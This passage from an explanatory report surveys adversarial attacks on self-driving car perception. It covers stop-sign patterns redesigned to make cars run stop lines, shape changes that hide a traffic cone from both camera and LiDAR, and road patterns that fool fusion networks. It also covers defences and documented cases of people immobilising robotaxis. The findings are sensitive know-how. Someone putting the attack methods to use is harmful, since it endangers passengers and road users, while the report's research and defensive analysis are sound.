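A detector's mistake has to pass through tracking, prediction, planning and braking before it can hurt anyone. These later stages can make the error worse or remove it. Li and colleagues expect errors to grow, so that a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions. Some of the most direct tests of this used stop signs. They show how the rest of a driving system handles a detector's mistakes, but they aren't evidence about false motion, because signs don't move.

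### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether three published methods for hiding a stop sign from a camera would make a car cross the stop line. Each method puts a printed pattern on the sign. The team tested five pairings of method and detector.

The researchers first filmed the printed signs outdoors from the position of a passing car, from 45 metres away down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then recreated these results in a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at a certain distance, the simulation randomly dropped 60% of the detections there. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller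 from openpilot, which together drove the simulated car.

The patterns hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, yet the car stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Each time, the tracker registered the sign before the last point where the car could brake in time. At 30 mph, that point was about 15 metres from the stop line. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames with one of the patterns. If the misses are independent, the chance of six in a row, enough to make some trackers drop an object, is less than one in a million.

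The 45% average also overstates the patterns' effect. The highest rate for any pairing, 71.2%, is an average over nine distance ranges, but in five of those ranges, all beyond 20 metres, the detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either. By the same calculation, an unaltered stop sign would have gone undetected about 66% of the time.

The simulation may have overestimated how well the car would track the sign, because its missed detections were independent of one another. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle can cause several misses in a row, which are more likely than scattered ones to make a tracker drop the sign.

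### Aiming at the distance that matters

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the patterns with the whole car in mind. Their first change concerned the size of the sign in the image. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f · L / D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car drives at a constant speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames for each pixel of size is

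η · L · f / (v · s²)

The car therefore records far more frames in which the sign looks small than in which it looks large. Earlier designers trained their patterns on all sizes equally often.

The second change was to concentrate on the distances at which hiding a sign could affect the outcome, where the car is near enough for the detector to see the sign but still far enough away to stop.

| Average over three pairings | Original patterns | Redesigned patterns |
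|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector missed the sign, all distances | 55% | 74% |
| The same, within the critical stretch | 31% | 69% |
| Runs in which the car crossed the stop line | 0% | 72% |

The usual score rose by only a third, but the car went from always stopping to usually failing to stop. The redesigned patterns were least effective against the two newer detectors at 25 mph, with violation rates of 10% and 40%. A slow car can stop even if it detects the sign late, and the patterns were weakest at close range.

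The original result of no violations also depended on strong braking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the tracker and brake settings, one of the original patterns caused violations in 18% of runs at 35 mph. Violations occurred when braking was limited to 3.4 metres per second squared, but not when the car could brake at 6. At that speed, the car needs about 36 metres to stop with the gentler braking and 20 metres with the stronger braking. The pattern hid the sign well at 36 metres but poorly at 20, so limiting braking for comfort also made the attack more effective.

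Later stages of the driving system don't always correct the error, even when the attack wasn't designed to affect them. In simulations, collisions occurred in 47% of runs with a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from the detector, and in 82% after the researchers redesigned it. They give no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions. They also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and they didn't test the attack on a real car.

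### Sign recognition in cars on sale

A simulated car built from open-source parts may also behave differently from a commercial one. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same three methods on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They didn't have access to the manufacturers' software, so they designed the patterns using two public detectors and relied on those patterns also working on the cars.

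Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public detector. The researchers drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times per combination, and checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. The tests used production vehicles (level 5) but did not measure how the cars drove in response to the signs.

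The pattern never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to a model the attacker didn't know.

Products can also be easier to fool than research models. One of the two successful combinations used a method that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so this car was more vulnerable than the research models. The method with the best original transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although it had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car in earlier work. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. Evidently, a pattern that reliably fools one product can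 be useless against another. The individual results are also uncertain because each combination was run only three times. The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 56% for no successes and 44% to 100% for three.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds. These cars apparently store a sign's location until they have passed it.

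This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. If a car has n separate opportunities to detect a sign, and pᵢ is the attacker's chance of success at opportunity i, then

chance of hiding a real sign = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

With ten independent opportunities, an attacker who succeeds 90% of the time at each one hides a real sign in only 35% of attempts. An attacker who succeeds just 20% of the time at each one makes the car register a false sign in 89% of attempts. When the researchers took the memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

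The result doesn't apply directly to false motion. A car can safely remember where a sign stands, but the remembered position of another vehicle is soon out of date. The study does show more generally that outsiders can't use a research model's score to predict how a product will respond, because the product may have features they don't know about.

### Does a second sensor catch the error?

Many self-driving cars combine data from cameras, LiDAR and radar, a technique called sensor fusion. In late fusion, separate software detects objects in each sensor's data, and a later step matches the results. In early fusion, one network combines the sensors' data, or features extracted from the data, before detecting objects. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that only a few had targeted fusion.

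Fusing camera and LiDAR measurements might help, but one common method protects the car only if the attacker targets the sensor that gets less weight. This method weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is the sensor's typical error. Suppose a camera typically misplaces a parked car by 0.6 metres and a LiDAR by 0.2 metres. The camera then gets 10% of the weight and the LiDAR 90%. If a pattern makes the camera's box drift towards the road at 0.5 metres per second, the combined box drifts at only 0.05 metres per second. If cardboard makes the LiDAR's box drift at 0.5 metres per second instead, the combined box drifts at 0.45 metres per second.

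Developers also have to decide what the car does when one sensor detects an object and another doesn't. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an object, attackers will find it harder to hide an obstacle but easier to fake one. Requiring both sensors to agree has the opposite effect.

An attacker may also be able to fool a car's camera and LiDAR at once by changing an object's shape, which alters both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections. Stickers, by contrast, barely affect a LiDAR. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface by an average of about 3.4 centimetres until neither sensor's detector recognised it. They needed full knowledge of both detectors. Random dents of about the same size worked only 8% of the time.

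In 100 recorded scenes with the objects added by computer, at least 91% of the attacks succeeded for every combination of object and detector pair. In a closed-loop simulation, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. Fusion could not help because both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame.

There is less physical evidence. On a real road, the researchers tested only LiDAR, using a 75-centimetre cube. The detector found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in 1 of 108. They tested camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road, where a small altered cone went undetected at 18 of 20 positions. At full scale, those positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the car. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs almost 6 metres to stop even if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so this test didn't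 cover distances at which the car could still stop in time.

Early fusion has a different weakness. The network mixes camera and LiDAR data, so corrupted image features can spoil the combined result even when the LiDAR data is accurate. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) exploited this to attack six fusion models, using only printed patterns aimed at the camera.

They first searched for the parts of the image where a pattern would do most damage. The search adjusts a perturbation and a mask, which controls where the perturbation applies, to minimise

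L_adv + λ · L_mask

The first term falls as the model becomes less confident that it sees any objects. The second falls as the mask shrinks, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The mask therefore remains only where it helps the attacker most. For some models, that was on the objects themselves, while for others it also included the background, so a pattern on the road could hide nearby pedestrians or cars.

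Patterns on a target object reduced the models' average confidence in it from 0.728 to 0.156. Two models were also sensitive to the background, and patterns placed there cut a standard measure of their detection accuracy from 0.824 to 0.353. However, a pattern on the road that disrupted one model had no effect on another, so the attacker needs to know which model the car uses. The stop-sign tests also showed that a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

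Both studies show that fusion does not make a car immune to attack, but they concern hiding objects rather than creating false motion. To create false motion in a late-fusion system that requires agreement, an attacker would have to shift the boxes from both sensors in the same direction, by similar amounts, over several frames. That is probably harder than making both detectors miss an object. In early fusion, corrupting one sensor might be enough, but Cheng and colleagues designed their patterns to hide objects, not to shift their boxes.

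Khan, Islam and Hasan created a false object by combining an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false signals sent to the LiDAR, but they tested this combination only in a digital simulation.

### Checking whether the motion makes sense

Software can also check for contradictions in what it perceives. PercepGuard, from the 2023 paper *That Person Moves Like a Car*, is designed to detect attacks that change an object's label. If a pattern makes the detector label a car as a pedestrian, the object's width of nearly two metres and a speed that may reach 50 km/h are evidence that the label is wrong. Attacks that fake motion usually create no such contradiction, which is why PercepGuard caught so few of the cardboard attacks.

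*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists other defences that check for consistency. These include PhyScout, which checks across space and time, and ADoPT, which checks whether individual LiDAR points are consistent from one scan to the next. Checking individual points is suited to detecting false laser signals, which tend to jump around, but it would probably miss cardboard, because cardboard is a real object that stays in place.

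A more promising check for false motion is to compare the speed of the box with the speed that a radar measures. But a radar barely registers sideways movement at a distance, as the earlier example of a car parked 3 metres to one side showed. Even when that car is 5 metres ahead, a false sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second would produce a disagreement of only about 0.26 metres per second. The disagreement becomes clear only when the victim vehicle has almost passed the parked car, and at 15 metres per second the vehicle covers those last 5 metres in a third of a second.

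False alarms limit every such check. If the software tracks 30 objects ten times a second and wrongly flags one measurement in 10,000, it will raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. The software also has to decide what to do after an alarm. If it brakes, an attacker who wanted the car to brake has succeeded. If it ignores the suspicious movement, the car may hit another that really is pulling out. It could slow the car gently until the evidence improves, but this would still cause some delay and might annoy the drivers behind.

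### Several possible futures and a stream of new plans

A false track next reaches the predictor, which may return several possible paths. How much an unlikely path matters depends on how the planner weighs it. A simple planner might brake when

probability of a collision × cost of a collision > cost of braking

If a planner weights a collision 20 times as heavily as braking, it brakes once the predicted probability of a collision exceeds 5%. An attack that raises the predicted probability of a parked car pulling out from 2% to 10% would then make the victim vehicle brake, even though the forecast still favors the car staying parked. A planner that considered only the most likely path would drive on, but it would also ignore a real 10% risk. Considering several futures can therefore amplify the effect of a small forecast error. Robust training of the predictor could reduce that error before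 it reaches the planner.

Frequent replanning limits the effect of a single false forecast. If the software makes a new plan ten times a second and only one of its forecasts is false, the car brakes for about a tenth of a second. At 3 metres per second squared, it slows by 0.3 metres per second, or about 1 km/h. But some planners might stick to a decision for a while to avoid jerky driving. If a planner kept braking for two seconds after a false forecast, that one forecast would slow the car as much as twenty in a row would without the delay.

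### When one network does all the driving

An end-to-end system has no separate tracker to filter out a brief error. Ju and colleagues expect lasting errors to mislead it too, because it still needs a consistent view of nearby road users over time. They make the same argument about vision-language-action systems, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo, which combine visual perception, reasoning and the choice of action in one model.

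That is plausible, but it leaves open how large or long-lasting the error has to be. A network that reads several seconds of video might average out a short disturbance, as a tracker does, or it might learn to react to one suspicious frame because early braking improved its training score. Li and colleagues point to another possible weakness. Many newer models use the same general-purpose image encoders, such as CLIP, to turn a picture into a list of numbers that the rest of the model processes. An attack on a shared encoder could affect every system built on it, so attacks might transfer more easily between these systems than they did between the specialised detectors in the camouflage study.

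The closed-loop simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues and by Cao, Wang and colleagues used modular software, so their collision and violation rates don't apply to these newer systems. A fair comparison would have both designs drive the same simulated street, with and without the attack. The tests should measure how much speed the car loses and how close it comes to other road users. If a language model also explains its decisions, the car could still drive unsafely despite a sensible explanation, or safely despite a poor one.

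### How long does the car have to brake?

Suppose an attack makes a self-driving car brake needlessly while travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A human driver is following at the same speed, one second (15 metres) behind. The car brakes at 3 metres per second squared until it stops. The human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard.

Both cars need 37.5 metres to stop once they start braking, but the following car first travels another 22.5 metres during its driver's reaction time. The gap is only 15 metres, so the cars collide about 4.1 seconds after the victim vehicle began to brake. At that moment, the following car is travelling 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h) faster than the victim vehicle. The following driver could only just avoid the crash by braking at 3.75 metres per second squared.

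Suppose the victim vehicle brakes at the same rate for only half a second and then holds its new speed. The gap shrinks by about 1.9 metres before the driver behind reacts and by another 0.4 metres while that driver slows to match, which leaves almost 13 metres.

More generally, if the victim vehicle brakes at a rate a for a time T, and the driver behind does exactly the same after a reaction time τ, the gap shrinks by

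a · T · τ

The following table uses the same values as the example, with a gap of 15 metres at the start.

| Duration of braking at 3 m/s² | Speed lost | Reduction in the gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s | 2.3 m | 12.8 m left |
| 1 s | 3 m/s | 4.5 m | 10.5 m left |
| 2 s | 6 m/s | 9 m | 6 m left |
| 3.3 s | 10 m/s | 15 m | The cars touch |
| 5 s (full stop) | 15 m/s | 22.5 m without a collision | Collision |

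The peak braking rate is the same in every row, so it isn't enough to tell whether the braking is dangerous. If the three frames in the hard-braking test by Ju and colleagues span one second and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared throughout, the gap in this example shrinks by 4.5 metres. That doesn't cause a crash, but it is unpleasant and leaves less room for a second mistake. If the driver behind were following by only 0.3 seconds, the same braking would close the gap completely.

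If an attacker hides a real obstacle, a separate automatic emergency braking system in the victim vehicle may still detect it and prevent a collision, although Cao, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which such systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. If the attacker creates false motion, the victim vehicle's emergency system can't undo the unnecessary braking, and may add to it if it relies on the same false track. An emergency system in the car behind does help in this case. If that car reacted in 0.3 seconds instead of 1.5, it would need a gap of only 4.5 metres to stop safely behind the victim vehicle.

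## Have people manipulated driverless cars on public roads?

People have repeatedly stopped driverless taxis on public roads, most often in San Francisco. They have used traffic cones, their own bodies and a booking app. Witnesses, videos or police reports document these events, which puts them at the top of the six levels of evidence. In most cases, the car correctly detected what was there, and people stopped it by exploiting its caution.

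### Cones on the bonnet

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and General Motors' Cruise. State regulators were about to decide whether the two companies could carry paying passengers at all hours, and the group wanted to stop the expansion. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) watched four members at work on the evening of 8 July. They met at about 9.30 pm and reached their third and last target at 10.40 pm.

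A car with a cone on its bonnet stays put until a technician comes to reset it, according to the Californian broadcaster KION. The group said it disabled only empty cars. Waymo called the protest "vandalism", and Cruise replied that its cars gave free rides to late-night workers. KQED's *SF activists protest, immobilize driverless cars with traffic cones* reports that the regulators approved the expansion in August by three votes to one. The companies said they had about 400 cars on the streets at night, so disabling three in an evening barely affected the service, though a stopped car can still block a street.

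Neither company told KQED why a cone disables a car. According to Futurism's *End of the Road*, the software perceives the cone as a traffic obstacle. If so, the cone is a borderline case between exploiting caution and causing a perception error. The car correctly detects a real cone, but the software evidently doesn't account for the cone being on the bonnet, where it moves with the car instead of marking a place to avoid. A human driver would get out and remove it. Celik and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, developers were not testing for malicious acts of this kind, although companies may do so without publishing the results.

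### People who stand in the way

A person can hold a driverless car in place by standing in front of it. Two men trapped a Waymo passenger this way at a red light (San Francisco Standard, *Viral video captures men trapping woman in Waymo*, 2024), and the car stayed still after the light turned green (PCMag, *Men Stall Waymo Driverless Car to Catcall Female Passenger Inside*, 2024). Later cases were more violent. Griffith interviewed passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles for *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, and Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) covers an attack in San Francisco's Marina district.

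| Date and place | What people did | What the car did | How it ended | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, Mission and Ninth streets, San Francisco | Two men stood in front and asked the passenger for her phone number | Stayed still, even on green | Waymo's support staff assisted the passenger | The San Francisco Standard |
| May 2025, Los Angeles | Five men on e-bikes surrounded the car and demanded that the passenger open up | Stopped | The men gave up after about five minutes | Griffith |
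| January 2026, San Francisco | A man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill the three passengers | Stayed still | After about six minutes, onlookers distracted him and the car drove off | Griffith |
| May 2026, Marina district, San Francisco | Two people attacked the car and shattered the windscreen | Stayed still for about ten minutes | Police classified it as "malicious mischief" | Barmann |

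The January case is the best supported because the *New York Times*, which first published Griffith's article, reviewed a police report that matched the passenger's account. The passenger called Waymo during the attack, and the support staff told him they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby.

The man in Los Angeles, however, didn't think a human driver would have been better. He said that a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and that the car's exterior cameras reassured him. A car that won't push through people is also an easy target for a crowd. Mollman (2024) reports that in February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, people surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set it alight with fireworks.

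### Fifty cars in a dead-end street

In July 2025, a software engineer named Riley Walz gathered about 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk, and they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Hoodline (2025) gives the location as Telegraph Hill Boulevard, near Coit Tower. The cars arrived and formed a queue. According to Walz's account in Bedigan (2025), nobody got in, the cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. Waymo eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning.

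Walz called this a DDoS (distributed denial of service), an attack that overwhelms a server with requests from many computers. Bedigan also quotes him comparing it to the end of a big concert, which is closer to what happened. The orders were real, the street really was full of cars, and the three or four human drivers who came along drove around them. Most public information about the event comes from Walz, who announced it three months later.

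### Other drivers

There is less evidence of other drivers exploiting a driverless car's caution. In the clearest example, the drivers were police acting lawfully. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that on 6 November, apparently in 2025, the California Highway Patrol was slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo tried to get past the patrol cars. It stayed back with the other traffic only after officers steered into its path, so human drivers can evidently make the car give way by blocking it.

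A driver can also take advantage of a robotaxi without obstructing it. *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted with a new form of harassment* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) describes several young men who followed a robotaxi at night, driving close to it and shouting at the women inside. One passenger feared the car would lead the men to her home and didn't know how to change its route. The men relied on the car continuing to its destination, which is a different weakness from stopping too readily. Neither case resembles the precisely timed manoeuvres that researchers have found in simulation.

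### Why correct perception is enough

A person can keep a stopped car from moving by standing two metres in front of it, even when all of its software works correctly. The software perceives the person and predicts their motion, but finds no path that keeps a safe distance, so the car waits.

This kind of manipulation avoids most of the difficulties that limit adversarial examples. The person doesn't need a copy of the detector, a computed path or a particular viewing angle. The same act should work on any car that waits for people, whatever its software, for as long as the person stays. A better detector would not help, just as it would not help against the roadside boxes that halted an overcautious planner. However, someone who blocks a car in person has to stand in front of its cameras, while someone who places a cone can leave.

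A blocked car stands still, which can frighten its passengers, delay traffic and hold up an ambulance. None of these incidents shows anyone with the more precise control that some attacks on perceived motion are meant to give, such as making a car swerve into another vehicle or brake hard at a chosen moment.

### A game of chicken at the crossing

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse what happens when pedestrians know that a car will always give way. Its model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The article first appeared online in 2016, before San Francisco had robotaxis.

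In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball applies this to a crossing without traffic lights. On most streets, pedestrians let cars go first even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking. A driverless car removes that doubt about the driver, so a pedestrian who steps out far enough ahead for the car to stop can cross "with impunity".

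The table below illustrates the game with invented numbers. Each cell gives the pedestrian's loss and then the car's, where one unit is the loss from a short delay.

| | Car gives way | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, 1 | 1,000, 500 |
| Pedestrian waits | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each side does best if the other gives way, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The pedestrian's choice therefore depends on how likely the car is to drive on. Let p be that probability once the pedestrian has stepped out, H the cost of being hit and W the cost of waiting. If the police also fine some of the people who step out, let q be the chance of a fine and F its cost. Stepping out is worthwhile if

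p · H + q · F < W

With H = 1,000 and W = 1, and no fines, the pedestrian should step out only if fewer than one car in 1,000 would fail to stop.

| Situation | Expected cost of stepping out | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, of whom 1 in 500 fails to stop | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| Driverless cars that always stop | 0 | 1 | Step out |
| The same cars, with a 1% chance of a fine worth 50 units | 0.5 | 1 | Step out |
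| The same cars, with a 2% chance of a fine worth 100 units | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| Driverless cars, of which 1 in 500 fails to stop | 2 | 1 | Wait |

Fines can restore the old behaviour, but only if they are likely or large enough. The last row shows why unpredictable yielding is a poor alternative. It deters people only if they believe the car might hit them. If the risk is real, the cars hit 2,000 of every million people who step out anyway. If the company only makes the car look less likely to stop, for instance by having it brake later or edge forward, regular pedestrians may learn that it always stops in the end.

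Mixed traffic offers some protection even without either measure. If pedestrians can't tell which cars are driverless, and human drivers fail to stop one time in 500, pedestrians are still better off waiting as long as more than half of the cars have human drivers. But they can easily recognise a robotaxi with spinning sensors on its roof.

Stopping distance also sets a limit. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, so it will hit a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, however cautious its software is. The table also leaves out anyone driving behind. Griffith cites a 2023 study that found self-driving cars twice as likely as human drivers to be involved in rear-end collisions, though Waymo disputes this with its own data. If sudden yielding contributes to such crashes, pedestrians who step out also endanger people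 in the vehicles behind.

Someone who blocks a car on purpose has different incentives from someone trying to cross the road. The men in San Francisco who wanted a phone number were trying to keep the car stopped, so the inconvenience of waiting to cross didn't affect their decision. They had a reason to leave only if staying caused them trouble or they lost interest.

### Do people take advantage?

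In HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball said the model was a way to analyse possible outcomes and "certainly not a prediction". He had not tried the theory himself when UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* profiled his work, saying he wanted to step in front of an autonomous vehicle but always saw them "a bit too late".

The blocking incidents are a weak test of the model. They confirm that the car gives way, but the model's main claim is about ordinary pedestrians who step out to save a few seconds, which rarely makes the news. The incidents also don't show how often people block cars. Waymo made 15 million trips in 2025, according to Griffith, and its spokeswoman called the January attack a "rare occurrence". If people had deliberately blocked 100 cars that year, to take a hypothetical number, that would be one trip in 150,000. The growth in trips is some evidence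 that pedestrians have not made the service unworkable, but it doesn't rule out many short delays.

Crowds can produce something like the predicted gridlock without anyone intending it. In a letter that Barmann quotes, San Francisco's mayor wrote that Waymo cars got stuck in traffic lanes and blocked key streets after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, having struggled with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Uber, which competes with Waymo in the city, also blamed Waymo for the gridlock. Waymo replied that it had successfully served some of the city's biggest events.

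The cars' behaviour is also changing, which makes older observations less useful. According to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked By a Robot Hater?* (2026), Waymo's cars drive somewhat more aggressively and more like humans than when they first appeared in San Francisco, though they remain very cautious near crossings. Pedestrians who notice the change might become more careful again.

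Researchers could test this directly by filming one crossing for several weeks and comparing how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same distance and speed. They might well find no difference, since people may wait out of habit or politeness, or because they doubt that the car has seen them. A driving simulator would give researchers more control, but volunteers would know that the car can't hurt them, which removes the fear that the model is about.

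### Has anyone faked motion on a public road?

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone using a crafted object, a pattern or a false signal to make a driverless car perceive nonexistent motion. In the closest case, which Griffith mentions, a man in San Francisco in 2024 tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside and effectively disabled it. He obstructed the car's view but didn't make it perceive a road user that wasn't there.

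The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The cases here come mostly from the press and from incident collections that rely on it, not from a systematic search of regulators' crash reports and company statements. An attack on perceived motion would also be hard to notice. A bystander can photograph a cone on a bonnet, but if a printed pattern made a car brake for a parked van, they would see only a car braking for no apparent reason. Driverless cars also stop unexpectedly without any attacker, as they did across San Francisco when a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights.

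Incident collections may not categorize such events helpfully either. The AI Incident Database lists the September 2024 blocking under "overreliance and unsafe use". OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the danger to the car's cautious programming. A search only for attacks on sensors or software could miss both entries, as well as a real sensor attack that the press had reported as a malfunction.

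Operators hold the best evidence and choose what to release. After the attack in the Marina district, the passenger asked Waymo for the car's video and the company refused. According to Barmann, the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. But after someone slashed the tyres of Waymo cars in June 2024, the San Francisco District Attorney charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism and said that cameras in the cars had captured every incident. To confirm an attack on perceived motion, investigators would need the video, the raw sensor data and proof of intent.

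### What operators and the law can do

Waymo's main protection for passengers is to keep the doors locked, stay on the phone and wait. Passengers can't take the wheel. The January victim wants the company to intervene when someone threatens riders, but driving off with a hostile person beside the car could injure that person or a bystander. Software that let the car push past attackers would also have to distinguish them from a drunk pedestrian or a police officer, and a mistake would do far more harm than a delay.

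Mass hailing is easier to deal with because a company can limit how many cars it sends to one street, much as Waymo did when it suspended rides nearby. Protecting the software against intruders would not have stopped the prank, since the participants did not break into anything. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, nevertheless treats it as a cybersecurity problem and notes that California requires operators to follow federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity.

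In 2024 Waymo also sued two people for a total of about $271,000 over damage to its cars, as Dodds reports in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis*. It sought about $22,000 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages from one of them, the man accused of slashing tyres. Courts have something definite to punish when cars are damaged, but obstruction alone has proved harder to stop. The Independent reports that residents of Santa Monica repeatedly blocked Waymo cars near two charging sites, a practice known as "stacking the Waymos". Police made no arrests despite several calls from staff, and Waymo failed to obtain a temporary restraining order against one of the residents.

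Since 1 July 2026, California's newest rules have let police cite driverless-car companies for their cars' traffic violations. Emergency workers can also send out a digital boundary around an incident, and the company must get its cars out within two minutes, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026). The law doesn't set specific penalties for repeated citations. A further rule will penalise companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, as Moon reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). A protester who put a cone on a robotaxi outside a fire station might therefore get its operator fined, unless the regulator excuses blockages that someone else caused.
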